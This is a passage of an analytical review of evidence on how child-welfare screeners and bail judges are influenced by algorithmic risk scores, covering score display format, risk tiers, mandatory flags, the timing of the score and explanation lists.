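*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a third county, a large one in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Its case management system could show scores to the teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon, which accidentally created a rougher test. The screen showed a number from 1 to 20 with a colour and a category from "very low" to "very high", so any effect comes from the whole display and not from the number alone. Vaithianathan helped to develop the Allegheny and Douglas tools.

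According to the paper's summary, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports and had no effect on higher-risk ones. That conclusion comes mainly from comparing reports where staff used the score with reports where they didn't. Supervisors chose when to consult it and may have done so more readily for certain kinds of case. An appendix compares reports by whether the score was available, which staff did not choose. The table adds up the coefficients from the fullest version of each analysis to give the percentage-point change in the chance of an investigation.

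| Risk category | Score available | Score used |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

The two columns show different results for high-risk reports. Where a score was available, teams became 8.5 points more likely to investigate high-risk reports relative to very-low-risk ones (standard error 3.2). This would mean that teams moved somewhat towards the score at both ends of the scale, as expected if staff gave it a little weight.

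Even the availability figures need caution, because morning and afternoon teams handled different mixes of reports. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of their reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. A comparison with the period before the launch could show whether the gap already existed. The paper presents its design as such a comparison, but Haim and Vaithianathan concede that unreliable timestamps made it impossible. The gap could therefore have causes unrelated to the score.

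The effects also faded within the study period, while staff consulted the tool more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned all they could from the scores or come to disregard them. In the first case, staff would keep making better decisions if the county removed the tool, while in the second they would be consulting it only as a formality.

### What screeners report about themselves

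In interviews, Allegheny's screeners described habits like those in the Douglas recordings. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues report that screeners assessed the case as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. Kawakami and colleagues, in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), found that screeners' reliance on the score depended on what they knew about a family beyond the model's data, their beliefs about what the tool could do, and pressure within the agency over its use.

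Screeners can feel such pressure even where the score carries no formal consequence. In the Douglas transcripts, one team decided to screen out a report but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". A screener in that position may go along with a high score without believing it, to avoid having to defend a disagreement. Decision records would count this as following the score.

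Interviews can show the reasons screeners give, but they are poor evidence that the score has no other influence on them. Most of the lawyers in the dice experiment thought the demand was irrelevant, but it still affected the sentences they gave. A screener who sincerely reports ignoring a score of 17 might still have given the family a lower rating if the score had been 4.

### Do these findings conflict?

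In Douglas County, scores almost never changed a decision that a team had discussed. This finding conflicts less than it appears to with the Colorado trial, in which access to scores seems to have changed which children investigators visited.

Neither study found that teams investigated high-scoring families more often than low-scoring ones. Because the trial had a control group and measured what happened to the children, it could also detect a change in which children teams investigated among those with the same score. For example, access to the score might lead a team to investigate one child with a 19 instead of another child with a 19. A regression on the score would not detect that swap, even if it mattered greatly to both children.

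The score could have produced the trial's results while leaving the great majority of decisions unchanged. Investigators found injuries 5.1 percentage points more often among the roughly 500 investigated children in the access group, which is about 27 more children, or just over 1 per cent of all children in the group. This is a minimum for the number of changed decisions, since some must have led investigators to children without injuries. Two reversals among the 70 to 100 scored reports in Douglas County would be a higher rate than 1 per cent.

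The two counties' teams also received the score at different times. Douglas County teams received it after they had reached a view, so it could change the outcome only if someone reopened the case in front of colleagues. Teams in the trial county heard it before deliberating. Transcripts of their meetings might therefore show no changes of mind, even if the score had influenced the discussion from the start. This is an inference from two counties that also differed in size, training and staff.

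The trial's benefits may be partly due to chance, because its main results are close to the threshold of statistical significance and no later trial has repeated them. The evidence that teams do not follow the number mechanically is much stronger, because it comes from both recorded discussions and a large randomised comparison. It is plausible that the number improves decisions by redirecting attention, but the evidence for this is a few modest differences in meeting notes.

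Allegheny's experience differs from both, because staff there investigated more of the high-scoring reports after the tool arrived. The risk class and flag beside the number may be part of the reason, but the sites also differ in who discusses a report. An Allegheny screener consults a supervisor, while the Colorado teams mostly had four to six people, any of whom could object to a score or explain it away. Nobody has tested whether a bare number would have as little effect on a screener working alone.

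## Do colour bands, tiers and flags steer decisions more than a number does?

Allegheny's screen sorted reports into categories as well as scoring them, and the county attached a rule to the top category. Either the categories or the rule could help explain why staff there investigated more high-scoring reports after launch, while the teams in the Colorado trial did not.

### How a category makes a cliff

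A score of 17 covers the 80th to 85th percentiles of predicted risk among past children, and a score of 18 covers the 85th to 90th. A child at percentile 84.9 and another at 85.1 have almost the same chance of placement, but they score 17 and 18. A child at percentile 80.1 also scores 17, although the gap in rank between that child and the one at 84.9 is 24 times as large.

A plain scale from 1 to 20 can also give nearly identical children different scores, but this does little harm because nothing marks the step from 17 to 18 as special. In the first version of the Allegheny tool, a placement score of 18 or more brought the mandatory flag and its approval rule, and a 17 brought neither. Two children with nearly the same risk could therefore be handled under different rules, while a child who only just reached 18 got the same flag as a child who scored 20.

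A category also suggests what to do. "Mandatory screen-in" names the decision, and even when the label is only "high", a screener can reasonably assume that somebody chose the cutoff and meant it to matter.

The word "risk" in a label can also mislead screeners. A member of the county's staff told Hornby Zeller Associates that the term needed clarifying, because staff mostly used it to mean an imminent danger of serious harm, while the tool forecast a repeat report or foster care. A screener who sees "high risk" may therefore mistake a two-year forecast for a warning of immediate danger. Screeners could make the same mistake with an 18 shown alone, but they wouldn't see the word "risk" on the screen.

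### What screeners made of the thermometer

Allegheny's staff gave their only published opinions on a graphic display in a survey in September 2016, two months after launch. Sixteen of the 21 screeners answered. Three found the thermometer very helpful, four somewhat helpful, one helpful to a limited degree and two not helpful at all, and six had no opinion.

The executive summary of the same evaluation says that 70 per cent of those with an opinion found the thermometer helpful "to a limited degree or not at all", but in the survey answers that share is 30 per cent. It reaches 70 per cent only if the four people who answered "somewhat helpful" are included. The two groups may have been swapped by mistake, since 70 per cent is also the share who found the thermometer somewhat or very helpful.

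Those who liked the graphic called it straightforward and easy to read. Critics wanted a larger number and a better colour scheme, and one screener thought a number alone would do. Another, a self-described visual learner, liked everything about it. These are the opinions of ten people, and they don't show whether the graphic affected decisions, because a screener could be influenced by a colour scale they dislike or unaffected by one they find helpful.

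In a follow-up survey in early 2017, 18 screeners reported how often the score informed their recommendations. Seven said always or mostly, six sometimes, and five rarely or never. Three of those who did not use it said they had already formed a recommendation before running the tool. The survey question excluded mandatory referrals, presumably because its writers expected the flag to determine those recommendations.

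No published study appears to have varied the colour of a risk display for hotline staff while keeping the rest of the screen the same. The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied showed a colour, a number and a category word together, so its results can't be attributed to the colour. Allegheny's later bar shades gradually from green to red, which at least avoids the two abrupt colour changes that red, amber and green bands would create.

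### How often staff followed the flag

Although the flag was called mandatory, it set a default that staff could override. Allegheny County reported, in a footnote to its summary of the first impact evaluation, that staff agreed with 61 per cent of automatic screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018. Other counts are higher. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in 66 per cent of flagged reports up to December 2017, and a research review by Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a finding that supervisors overrode only about a quarter. The counts cover different periods and may follow different rules. For example, a field screen that ended without an investigation could count as agreement in one and disagreement in another.

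Agreement with a flag is a poor measure of its influence. Before launch, staff already screened in around 60 per cent of the reports that would have met the threshold, so staff who ignored the flag might have agreed with it about that often. The rise after launch is better evidence that something changed, though most of the reports that met the threshold had no flag on the screen because of the fault.

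Staff had reasons not to follow the flag. Before launch, one administrator worried that the rule would force investigations even when nothing the caller said suggested a need for one. Some screeners objected to the flag on families the agency was already working with. One complained that "active cases are always high or mandatory", which would make the flag uninformative for those families. The tool's designers expected about a quarter of all reports to meet the threshold, and screeners may take an alert that common less seriously.

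The flag's effect is also hard to separate from that of the approval rule, because the county never used one without the other. Staff might have investigated just as many of these families if the county had kept the rule but removed the words "mandatory screen-in", and fewer if it had kept the words but dropped the rule.

Other rules also changed at launch. For example, the screeners' role in the decision changed, and the age below which a report about a child required a field screen fell from seven to four.

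### What the later evaluations can show

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* covers the period when labels had replaced numbers at the top and bottom of the scale. It compares about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the tool existed. In this comparison, the chance that staff would screen in a discretionary report rose by 2 percentage points overall, but it fell for lower-risk children and rose substantially for higher-risk ones. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who carried out the evaluation, trace an increase in screen-ins to children under the high-risk protocol.

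We would expect this if the high-risk label steered decisions. But the comparison is between a screen with labels and no tool at all, so it can't show whether those children would have fared differently if staff had seen a score of 18, 19 or 20 instead. Policy changes and the pandemic also separate the two periods.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, credit the protocol with an important part of the change. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. The researchers scored reports from 2013 onwards with the third version of the model and sorted them into low (1 to 12), medium (13 to 17) and high (18 to 20). Screen-ins rose mainly in the high group, where the gap in screen-in rates between reports involving black children and those involving white children also shrank by 6 percentage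 points, or about 65 per cent.

They then measured mistakes by whether a child entered foster care within six months. Among high-scoring reports, staff less often screened out a child who soon went into care, but they also investigated more families from which no child did. These apparently unnecessary investigations became less common among low- and medium-scoring reports. A default of investigating high-scoring reports would produce the pattern seen among them. The researchers think that catching more children in danger justified the extra investigations, partly because an investigation can bring a family help even if no child leaves home.

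But the fault weakens their explanation, because it removed the flag from most of the reports that qualified for it for at least the first seventeen months. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the fault as affecting a small fraction of reports, but the reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most screens also showed a wrong score. Screen-ins of high-scoring reports rose anyway, so the flag cannot have been the whole cause during that time. The third version's scores also differ from those that staff saw, so some families in the "high" group never qualified for the flag or label.

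A default that pushes every screener the same way should also make their decisions more alike, but the evidence is mixed. The county's first evaluation found no gain in consistency among 11 screeners, though it could have detected only a very large one. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, among 29 screeners, the racial gap in screen-in rates varied less from screener to screener after the tool was introduced.

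The low-risk label might offer a cleaner test of a label's effect than the high-risk label. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners need a supervisor's approval to go against the high-risk label but not the low-risk one, though the low-risk label still comes with a recommendation and a default. It covered about 4 per cent of reports at first and more after the county widened the rule in October 2019. No published study appears to compare reports just inside the low-risk protocol with those just outside it.

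Rittenhouse and colleagues mention unfinished work by Lacey and others that uses the high-risk threshold to study how investigations affect children. Researchers normally use a threshold this way when crossing it makes an investigation more likely, so the plan suggests that the investigation rate jumps there. The size of that jump has not been published.

### Tiers and recommendations in Kentucky's courts

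Kentucky's courts provide better evidence, because the state gave judges the risk tier first and a recommendation later. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies the state's bail decisions, which set what an arrested person must do to leave jail before trial. A court employee used a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to score the defendant from 0 to 24, then told a judge by telephone whether the defendant was low risk (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). Judges did not hear the score, and they usually decided within a few minutes.

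From June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 per cent. Decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed.

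Albright compared defendants whose scores were just above or below a boundary, before and after the law, to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the tier. The table shows how much more likely, in percentage points, defendants just on the lower-risk side were to get lenient bail than those just on the higher-risk side.

| Boundary | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
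| Low to moderate (5 and 6) | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Moderate to high (13 and 14) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 7.6 |

At the boundary between low and moderate, the judge heard a different word but got the same recommendation, or none, on both sides. The change of word was still associated with a difference of about 7 or 8 points between defendants only one point apart on the underlying checklist. This is the clearest measurement of a jump at a category boundary in the research on risk tools discussed here. The boundary between moderate and high also showed a jump before the law, but part of that jump arose because defendants just above the line more often had a previous felony conviction.

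Albright estimates that the recommendation raised a borderline defendant's chance of lenient bail by 7.6 percentage points, which means it changed about one in thirteen borderline decisions. Only 16 per cent of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, so the increase is nearly half of that base. The paper's headline figure of 50 per cent for marginal cases is this relative increase, not the share of decisions that changed.

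Judges granted lenient bail less often as scores rose from 0 to 5, but about equally often at every score from 6 to 13, all of which were labelled "moderate". Albright suggests that judges could easily recognise a defendant with almost no criminal history, but found it harder to tell a 6 from a 13 when both had the same label. Tiers can therefore lead people to treat different cases alike, and to treat similar cases differently when they fall on either side of a boundary.

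The data cover fewer than three months before the law, so the estimates of the earlier jumps are imprecise. Some judges may also not have consulted the risk tier until the law required it, in which case part of the apparent effect of the recommendation was due to the tier. Albright estimates that judges consulted the tier in about 81 per cent of cases before the law, and on that assumption the recommendation's effect falls from 7.6 points to 6.2.

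The recommendation was also backed by a legislature that wanted fewer people in jail. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to about 32 per cent of defendants, but the state recommended it for 90 per cent. To match the judges' existing practice, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4. A label added to a screen by a software team might influence decisions less, although the county's leadership does back Allegheny's defaults.

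Albright cites an earlier study by Cowgill as further support. Cowgill also compared defendants whose risk scores fell just above or just below a threshold, and found that the label affected what happened in their criminal cases. In both studies judges made the decisions, and the tier was tied to court procedures that have no equivalent at a hotline.

### Cover for a visible mistake

Kentucky judges already knew the defendant's risk tier, so new information is unlikely to explain why the recommendation changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that it changed how much blame a judge would face for a mistake. The public finds out when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a detained defendant would have behaved well. A judge who followed the state's recommendation could blame the state for a bad outcome, while one who released a defendant against it would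 be more exposed than if there had been no recommendation.

The same reasoning applies to a screener, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a screener gives the burden of an investigation a weight of 1, and the blame for closing a report on a child who later comes to serious harm a weight of 10. The screener will investigate whenever the chance of serious harm exceeds 10 per cent. If a low-risk label halves the blame, because the screener can point to the label, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If a high-risk label doubles the blame, the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

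A family with a 12 per cent chance of harm would then get an investigation if the screen showed only a number, but not if it showed the low-risk label. The screener estimates the risk at 12 per cent in both cases, so the effect resembles Green and Chen's finding that a score can change the standard people apply, and is not anchoring. A supervisor faces the same incentives and may be the one who has to answer for the decision.

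Albright did not observe judges weighing blame, and the evidence that they do is anecdotal, such as reports of New York judges who told courtrooms that the law had forced them to release people. A recommendation might also have influenced judges because they took it as an instruction or because it saved them thought.

Interviews show that at least some judges think about blame. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. Judges used scores selectively. One admitted citing a low score as a justification when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. Another relied on the score when there was no time to read the file. Judges often opened hearings by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, and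 when they disagreed with a score they used a stock phrase beginning with "despite".

The judges also feared press criticism if they released someone whom the tool had scored as high risk, but faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested. Some dismissed low scores when the charge alarmed them. A label that recommends leniency may therefore offer less protection from blame than one that recommends caution, although the Kentucky results show that it can still offer some.

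Esthappan's interviews concern motives and can't show how many decisions the scores changed or whether a category gave more cover from blame than a number. The four courts used different tools, and the study does not compare their formats. Hotline screeners don't stand for election, and their decisions rarely become public unless a child dies. Allegheny's screeners have described more ordinary pressures. In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, as Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises them, some felt pressed to follow the tool and others were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. A default that takes effort to change would add to that reluctance even if nobody feared blame.

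A recommendation that makes decisions more uniform doesn't necessarily make them fairer. In Kentucky, black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more black defendants followed it less often. In Allegheny's high-scoring group, the racial gap narrowed. One possible reason is that a Kentucky judge could set the recommendation aside with a couple of words, while an Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval. But Kentucky's recommendation favoured leniency and Allegheny's favoured intervention, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

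### Advice that names an action

Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked clinicians and laypeople to read summaries of mental health emergencies and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Some participants saw advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the model recommended an action, both clinicians and laypeople followed the advice and chose the police more often for black or Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were as even-handed as those of people who saw no advice.

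A "flag" in that experiment described a risk, but Allegheny's mandatory flag belongs with the advice that named an action. So does the low-risk label, which is worded "recommended screen out". The participants answered written vignettes online, with no supervisor and no record to defend, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be at a hotline.

It also conflicts somewhat with the Kentucky results, where a purely descriptive change from "low" to "moderate" was associated with a difference of several points. This is possibly because the Kentucky judges had only a few minutes and a short telephone summary, so the tier made up more of what they knew. A screener who has spent half an hour on a call and the family's records may be more like the participants who read the whole vignette.

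No published experiment appears to have tested, among hotline staff, a display that describes risk against one that recommends an action. The closest evidence comes from comparing counties. In the Colorado trial, which displayed a plain number, investigations of high-scoring children did not increase. In the western county, which displayed a number with a colour and a category word, investigations rose by under 5 percentage points for the two highest-risk groups, according to the more cautious of two analyses. In Allegheny, where the top category also carried a default and an approval rule, the increase among reports above the threshold was 12 or 13 points.

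The order of these results suggests that the action attached to a category matters more than its colour or wording. The evidence is weak because the counties differ in staffing, law and whether a team or a single screener makes the recommendation. Allegheny's records only partly support this interpretation, because screen-ins rose even among high-scoring reports that had lost their flag because of the fault. The approval rule did not apply to those reports, so neither the flag nor the rule can explain their share of the increase.

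## Does it matter when the score appears and what is shown beside it?

Counties also choose when staff see the score. The score can anchor a screener's first judgement only if they see it beforehand. If it appears later, the screener can still revise their judgement, but their first view can also act as an anchor. A screener who has just told a supervisor that a family looks like a 9 has a reason to stay near 9 when the score turns out to be 17.

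*Bias by Necessity*, one of the anchoring papers discussed earlier, gives a rough idea of how much the order could matter. Its results imply that people gave the anchor a weight of about 0.49 when they saw it before the background information and about 0.32 when they saw it afterwards. Nobody has measured these weights in hotline staff. If the same weights applied to them, a screener's rating would come out as follows.

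| | Rating if the score comes first | Rating if the score comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 6, own reading of the case 16 | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Score of 16, own reading of the case 6 | 10.9 | 9.2 |

Showing the score last gives it less influence on the screener's rating. This makes the rating more accurate if the 6 is an error and the family belongs at 16, but less accurate if the 6 is correct and the screener has missed something.

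### Douglas County tries both orders

About three months before launch, Douglas County's staff held mock screening meetings on recent reports, including some where the real decision had matched the score and some where it had not. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that staff made a decision, then saw the score and discussed whether to change their minds. They then learned what the real team had decided and what happened to the family over the following months. Staff broadly agreed that the scores helped them look beyond the allegation and consider the family's history, and several times somebody said they would have thought differently without the score.

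In the recordings of real meetings, by contrast, only two decisions changed after a team saw a high score. One possible reason is that the mock meetings showed staff how each case turned out, so they could see when a score had reflected something they had missed. A real team that screens out a family with a score of 19 may hear nothing more about them. Changing a decision in a mock meeting also had no real consequences.

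The county then had to decide whether to show the score first or last. Showing it first could save time and reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already holds, but showing it last might encourage critical thinking. Some people worried that teams would simply screen in a report if they saw a high score at the start.

Confirmation bias is not a clear reason to prefer either order, though. A team that sees a score of 19 first may look for reasons to investigate, while a team that decides first may look for reasons to dismiss the score. Staff in the recordings often did the latter.

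The county tried both orders over four weeks. For roughly the first two weeks, teams saw the score before they discussed a report. After that, they opened it only once they had made a preliminary decision, and the county kept this order. The account of the trial mentions a focus group but gives no screening rates for the two orders. The trial was probably too small for such rates to mean much. Two or three teams met each morning, and the meetings recorded later covered about five reports each, so the trial would have covered perhaps 200 to 300 reports. With half under each order, a gap of up to about 12 percentage points could easily have been chance. The county therefore based the rule on staff experience and its own reasoning rather than measured results.

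The rule also doesn't cover every report. The tool depends on an overnight process that matches people to state records, so the score isn't available until the day after the call, too late to use in an urgent response. Reports about young people in crisis go straight to a supervisor, who receives the score without a team discussion.

Even when a team follows the rule, it already knows the family's history when it judges the new allegation. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams first spent about three minutes on average looking up that history, then four and a half minutes on the caller's report. The score mostly summarises the same history. A team that had just read many earlier reports would interpret the new one in light of them, whether or not a score of 20 appeared at the end.

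### Guessing the score

The Douglas County staff who guessed scores before opening them relied on the family's history. One caseworker said a family with 29 earlier reports was bound to score high, and others expected low scores for families with no history. Staff also speculated about reports that arrived too late in the day to receive a score.

A guess of this kind is a prediction of what the tool will display, which isn't the same as a judgement of the child's risk. A caseworker who thought a family was safe could sensibly guess 18 because they knew the tool counts old reports. Guessing the score is therefore a poor substitute for committing to a view of the case.

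Comparing the score with what the team expected could, however, be a good way to notice faults. If a team expects a high score because of 29 earlier reports and the screen shows a 4, either the tool has failed to find the reports or the team has misunderstood the tool. Allegheny's faulty queries, which wrongly returned zeros, would have produced such surprises. But a surprise helps only if somebody follows it up, and Douglas County's staff tended to explain surprises away. Some of their expectations also rested on a mistaken idea of the tool's data.

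### When do Allegheny's screeners see it?

Allegheny's procedure has screeners rate risk and safety before they run the tool, so if they follow it, the score comes too late to anchor those ratings. The requirement in the county's FAQ is looser, because it sets a latest time for running the tool but no earliest time. The survey answers mentioned earlier suggest that some screeners do judge first.

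The order protects the screener more than the supervisor, because the published procedure has no step in which supervisors form a view before they see the score. If supervisors make the final decision, as the county says, the person with the most authority is also the most exposed to anchoring.

Virginia Eubanks reported in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that some Allegheny screeners had asked to change their own risk ratings after seeing the score. Eubanks took the requests as a sign that screeners thought the model was less likely to be wrong than they were.

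The county's web page says that Eubanks's piece contained "numerous inaccuracies" and links to a response dated 31 January 2018. In a reply that February, Eubanks (2018) defended her claims that the tool targets poor families and that a high enough score triggers an investigation automatically unless a supervisor intervenes. Nothing in her reply suggests that the county had disputed her account of the screeners' requests. This is weak support for the account, which still rests on her reporting alone, and she does not say how many screeners made such requests.

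Screeners could have had several reasons for these requests. A high score might have prompted a screener to notice a record they had overlooked, in which case changing the rating would be reasonable. The score might have raised the screener's own estimate without giving them any new evidence. Or the screener might still have agreed with the original rating but worried about how a "low" beside a 19 would look if the child later came to harm.

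Whatever the motive, a county has a good reason to refuse. A rating made before the score is a second opinion, and a supervisor can learn something from the fact that the two agree. Take the earlier estimate that an investigated child in a discretionary report has odds of placement of about 0.15, and that a score of 20 multiplies them by eight. Suppose that a screener's own rating of "high", made without the score, multiplies them by three. If the rating and the score are independent, the combined odds are

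0.15 × 3 × 8 = 3.6, or a chance of about 78 per cent.

If the screener changed the rating to "high" only because of the 20, it adds nothing, and the odds are

0.15 × 8 = 1.2, or a chance of about 55 per cent.

A supervisor who saw only "high" and 20 could not tell these situations apart. Keeping the original rating and letting the screener add a second one with a reason would let the supervisor distinguish them. A county that stored both ratings could also measure how much scores change its screeners' judgments, which no published study of Allegheny appears to have done. The factor of three is invented, and real ratings are never fully independent of the score because both draw on the same records.

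Screeners cannot alter a score, but the county's software lets them report scores that seem wrong or surprising.

### Never showing it to investigators

Both counties withhold the score from the staff who investigate. There was considerable debate about this in Douglas County. An investigator who didn't know that a high score had prompted the visit might be puzzled by an allegation that looked harmless, and might miss the chance to offer the family help. But knowing the score could interfere with the investigator's own judgement, so the county decided to withhold it. It also tried not to assign an investigation to anyone on the team that had screened the report.

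In 2019, Allegheny County was considering a change to its policy of withholding the score from investigators. It had not made one by April 2024, when its Department of Human Services stated that no investigator or caseworker ever sees the score. Because investigators don't see the score, their findings can serve as a check on the screening decision. If they knew that a family had scored 20, they might find more to worry about, which would make the tool look more accurate than it was.

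### Experiments that ask people to judge first

Outside child welfare, researchers have tested whether making their own judgement first protects people from bad advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI system's suggestion with a simple explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. These last three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than the first group, but they liked their designs less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from these designs. A county could therefore find that its staff most want to skip the procedure that best protects against wrong scores.

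*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) used a task closer to screening. Members of the public predicted whether offenders would be arrested again, and the researchers tested whether recording a provisional answer before seeing a risk tool's prediction changed their final answers. They found no sign that participants anchored on the tool's prediction. But participants judged dozens of short profiles and spent less than 10 seconds on most of them, whereas an Allegheny report typically takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, so the finding may not apply to screeners.

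Judging first can also lead people to ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system's help, either from the start or after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. This fits the table above, in which a late score has less influence of both kinds. It also resembles the Douglas meetings, where a surprising score seldom led a team to reopen a case.

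Deciding first did not lengthen the radiologists' work, and it probably added little time in Douglas County. An average report there took 12 minutes, of which 10.4 went to reading the history, reading the new report and the initial discussion, leaving less than two minutes for everything else, including the score. The average includes reports without a score, so those with one may have taken a little longer.

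More recent work does not settle which order is better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study, pathologists all made their own estimates before seeing the AI's figure, but still moved about halfway towards it. Making a judgement first therefore doesn't stop a number from influencing people, but the study can't show how much further they would have moved without that first estimate. The most encouraging field result comes from the Colorado trial reported in *Better Together*, where teams usually saw the score before they deliberated. Since no team saw it afterwards, the trial doesn't show that seeing the score early caused the result.

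The argument for having screeners judge a call before they see the score is strongest when the score may be wrong and they have time to form a view. It is weaker when the score is reliable and the family's history is too long to read, because a screener facing hundreds of old records may need the score to know where to look.

### Does the score replace the search?

A screener who records a rating before running the tool can still rely too much on the score if they don't read the records. Allegheny County reports that more than 60 per cent of the screeners it surveyed "rarely" or "never" made an additional search of the records when the score was high. Most of those who did not search said either that they had already searched earlier in the process, which is harmless, or that the score was already based on the same data.

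The second reason is risky because it assumes that the tool found the data. During the fault it often did not, and screeners could probably correct wrong scores because they could read the records themselves. The county's system also sometimes holds one person under two identities, and the score can then leave out the records under the second. A screener who searches by name might find both identities.

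Veale (2019), in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, reviewed a different Allegheny tool, one for offering voluntary services to families with newborns, but drew lessons from the screening tool. He argued that the county should keep investing in ClientView so that staff have a workable alternative to the score. He also warned that staff short of time tend to rubber-stamp a machine's output. If a county uses the score to justify giving staff less time for each report, they can no longer do the search that makes it possible to disagree. Staff also need to be able to disagree safely, and he recommended that managers study why staff depart from the score without appearing to blame them.

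Putting the records on the same screen as the score would make the score easier to check, but screeners could also more easily read the records with the score already in mind. A county could avoid this by showing the records when the screener begins the report and the score only after the screener has entered a rating.

### Listing the reasons for a score

A score could also appear with the facts that produced it. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child welfare screeners on such a display in *Sibyl*. They chose a technique called local factor contributions, which lists the facts about a particular child and how much each raised or lowered the prediction. They tested the display on 12 people without child welfare expertise and 13 with it. A test that small can show what people find usable, but not how often the list helps them notice a wrong score.

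In a second 2022 paper, *"Why Do I Care What's Similar?"*, Kawakami and colleagues showed a range of interface concepts to 12 social workers who used a risk score in their screening decisions. The workers wanted to understand the score and to bring in what they knew about the family's circumstances. But some of the concepts led them to question the basis of statistical forecasting, including the idea that similar past cases are a guide to the family in front of them. That doubt is reasonable for someone deciding about one child, and even a clear chart of similar cases or a clear margin of error might not reassure them. The interviews were about proposed designs, so they show what workers wanted but not how the designs would have changed their decisions.

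An example shows which errors a list of each fact's contribution to the score would reveal. Many prediction models, including the first version of the Allegheny model, add a weight for each fact to get the logarithm of the odds. With invented weights, a model might start at −3 and add 0.3 for each previous report, 0.5 if the mother has been treated for addiction and 0.8 if the father has been in jail. The hungry boy has three previous reports, his mother has been in treatment, and his father has never been in jail.

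| What the model received | Contributions listed | Total | Chance of placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct records | Previous reports +0.9; treatment +0.5 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Previous reports wrongly returned as zero | Treatment +0.5 | −2.5 | 8% |
| Another man's jail record attached | Previous reports +0.9; jail +0.8; treatment +0.5 | −0.8 | 31% |

The wrong jail record appears near the top of the list, where a screener who knows that the man isn't the boy's father can spot it. The missing reports don't appear, so that error is harder to notice, especially if the display shows only the few largest contributions. Some methods compare each fact with the average family and would list zero reports as lowering the risk, but the contribution might be too small to make a short list.

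Lists of reasons may therefore help screeners catch scores that are too high more than scores that are too low. That would have been useful in Allegheny, where screeners seemed worse at correcting overestimates, but it would have helped less with the fault, which most often made scores too low. A simple fix is to show a few basic counts on every report, including zeros, so that a screener who knows a family has three previous reports could notice if the display showed none.

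Lists could also stop screeners counting the same fact twice. A screener who sees that an earlier case accounts for much of a score of 17 has less reason to treat that case as a further sign of risk. Lists would also replace guesswork about the tool. In the follow-up survey, 94 per cent of Allegheny's screeners said that they understood what the score predicts and 89 per cent that they understood its data sources, but the Douglas recordings suggest that such confidence can be misplaced. Staff there attributed high scores to alcohol or to allegations of sexual abuse without any means of checking. With a list, they could at least have based a decision to overrule the score on factors that the model had used.

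The list of what each factor contributed to the score can be confusing, however. Allegheny County reports that for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits lowered the score. A service's effect on the score depends on who received it, what kind it was, and how intensive and recent it was. Screeners might see benefits lower one family's score and raise another's, and conclude either that the tool is broken or that receiving benefits reflects on the parents. They could also easily mistake the factors that produced the score for causes of harm to children.

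Showing reasons beside a score can also make a wrong score more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Their participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions, and unlike screeners, they had no separate records to check an explanation against. Still, five plausible facts beside a score of 19 look like a finished argument, and a screener under pressure could copy them into the recommendation, where the supervisor would read the model's reasons as the screener's own.

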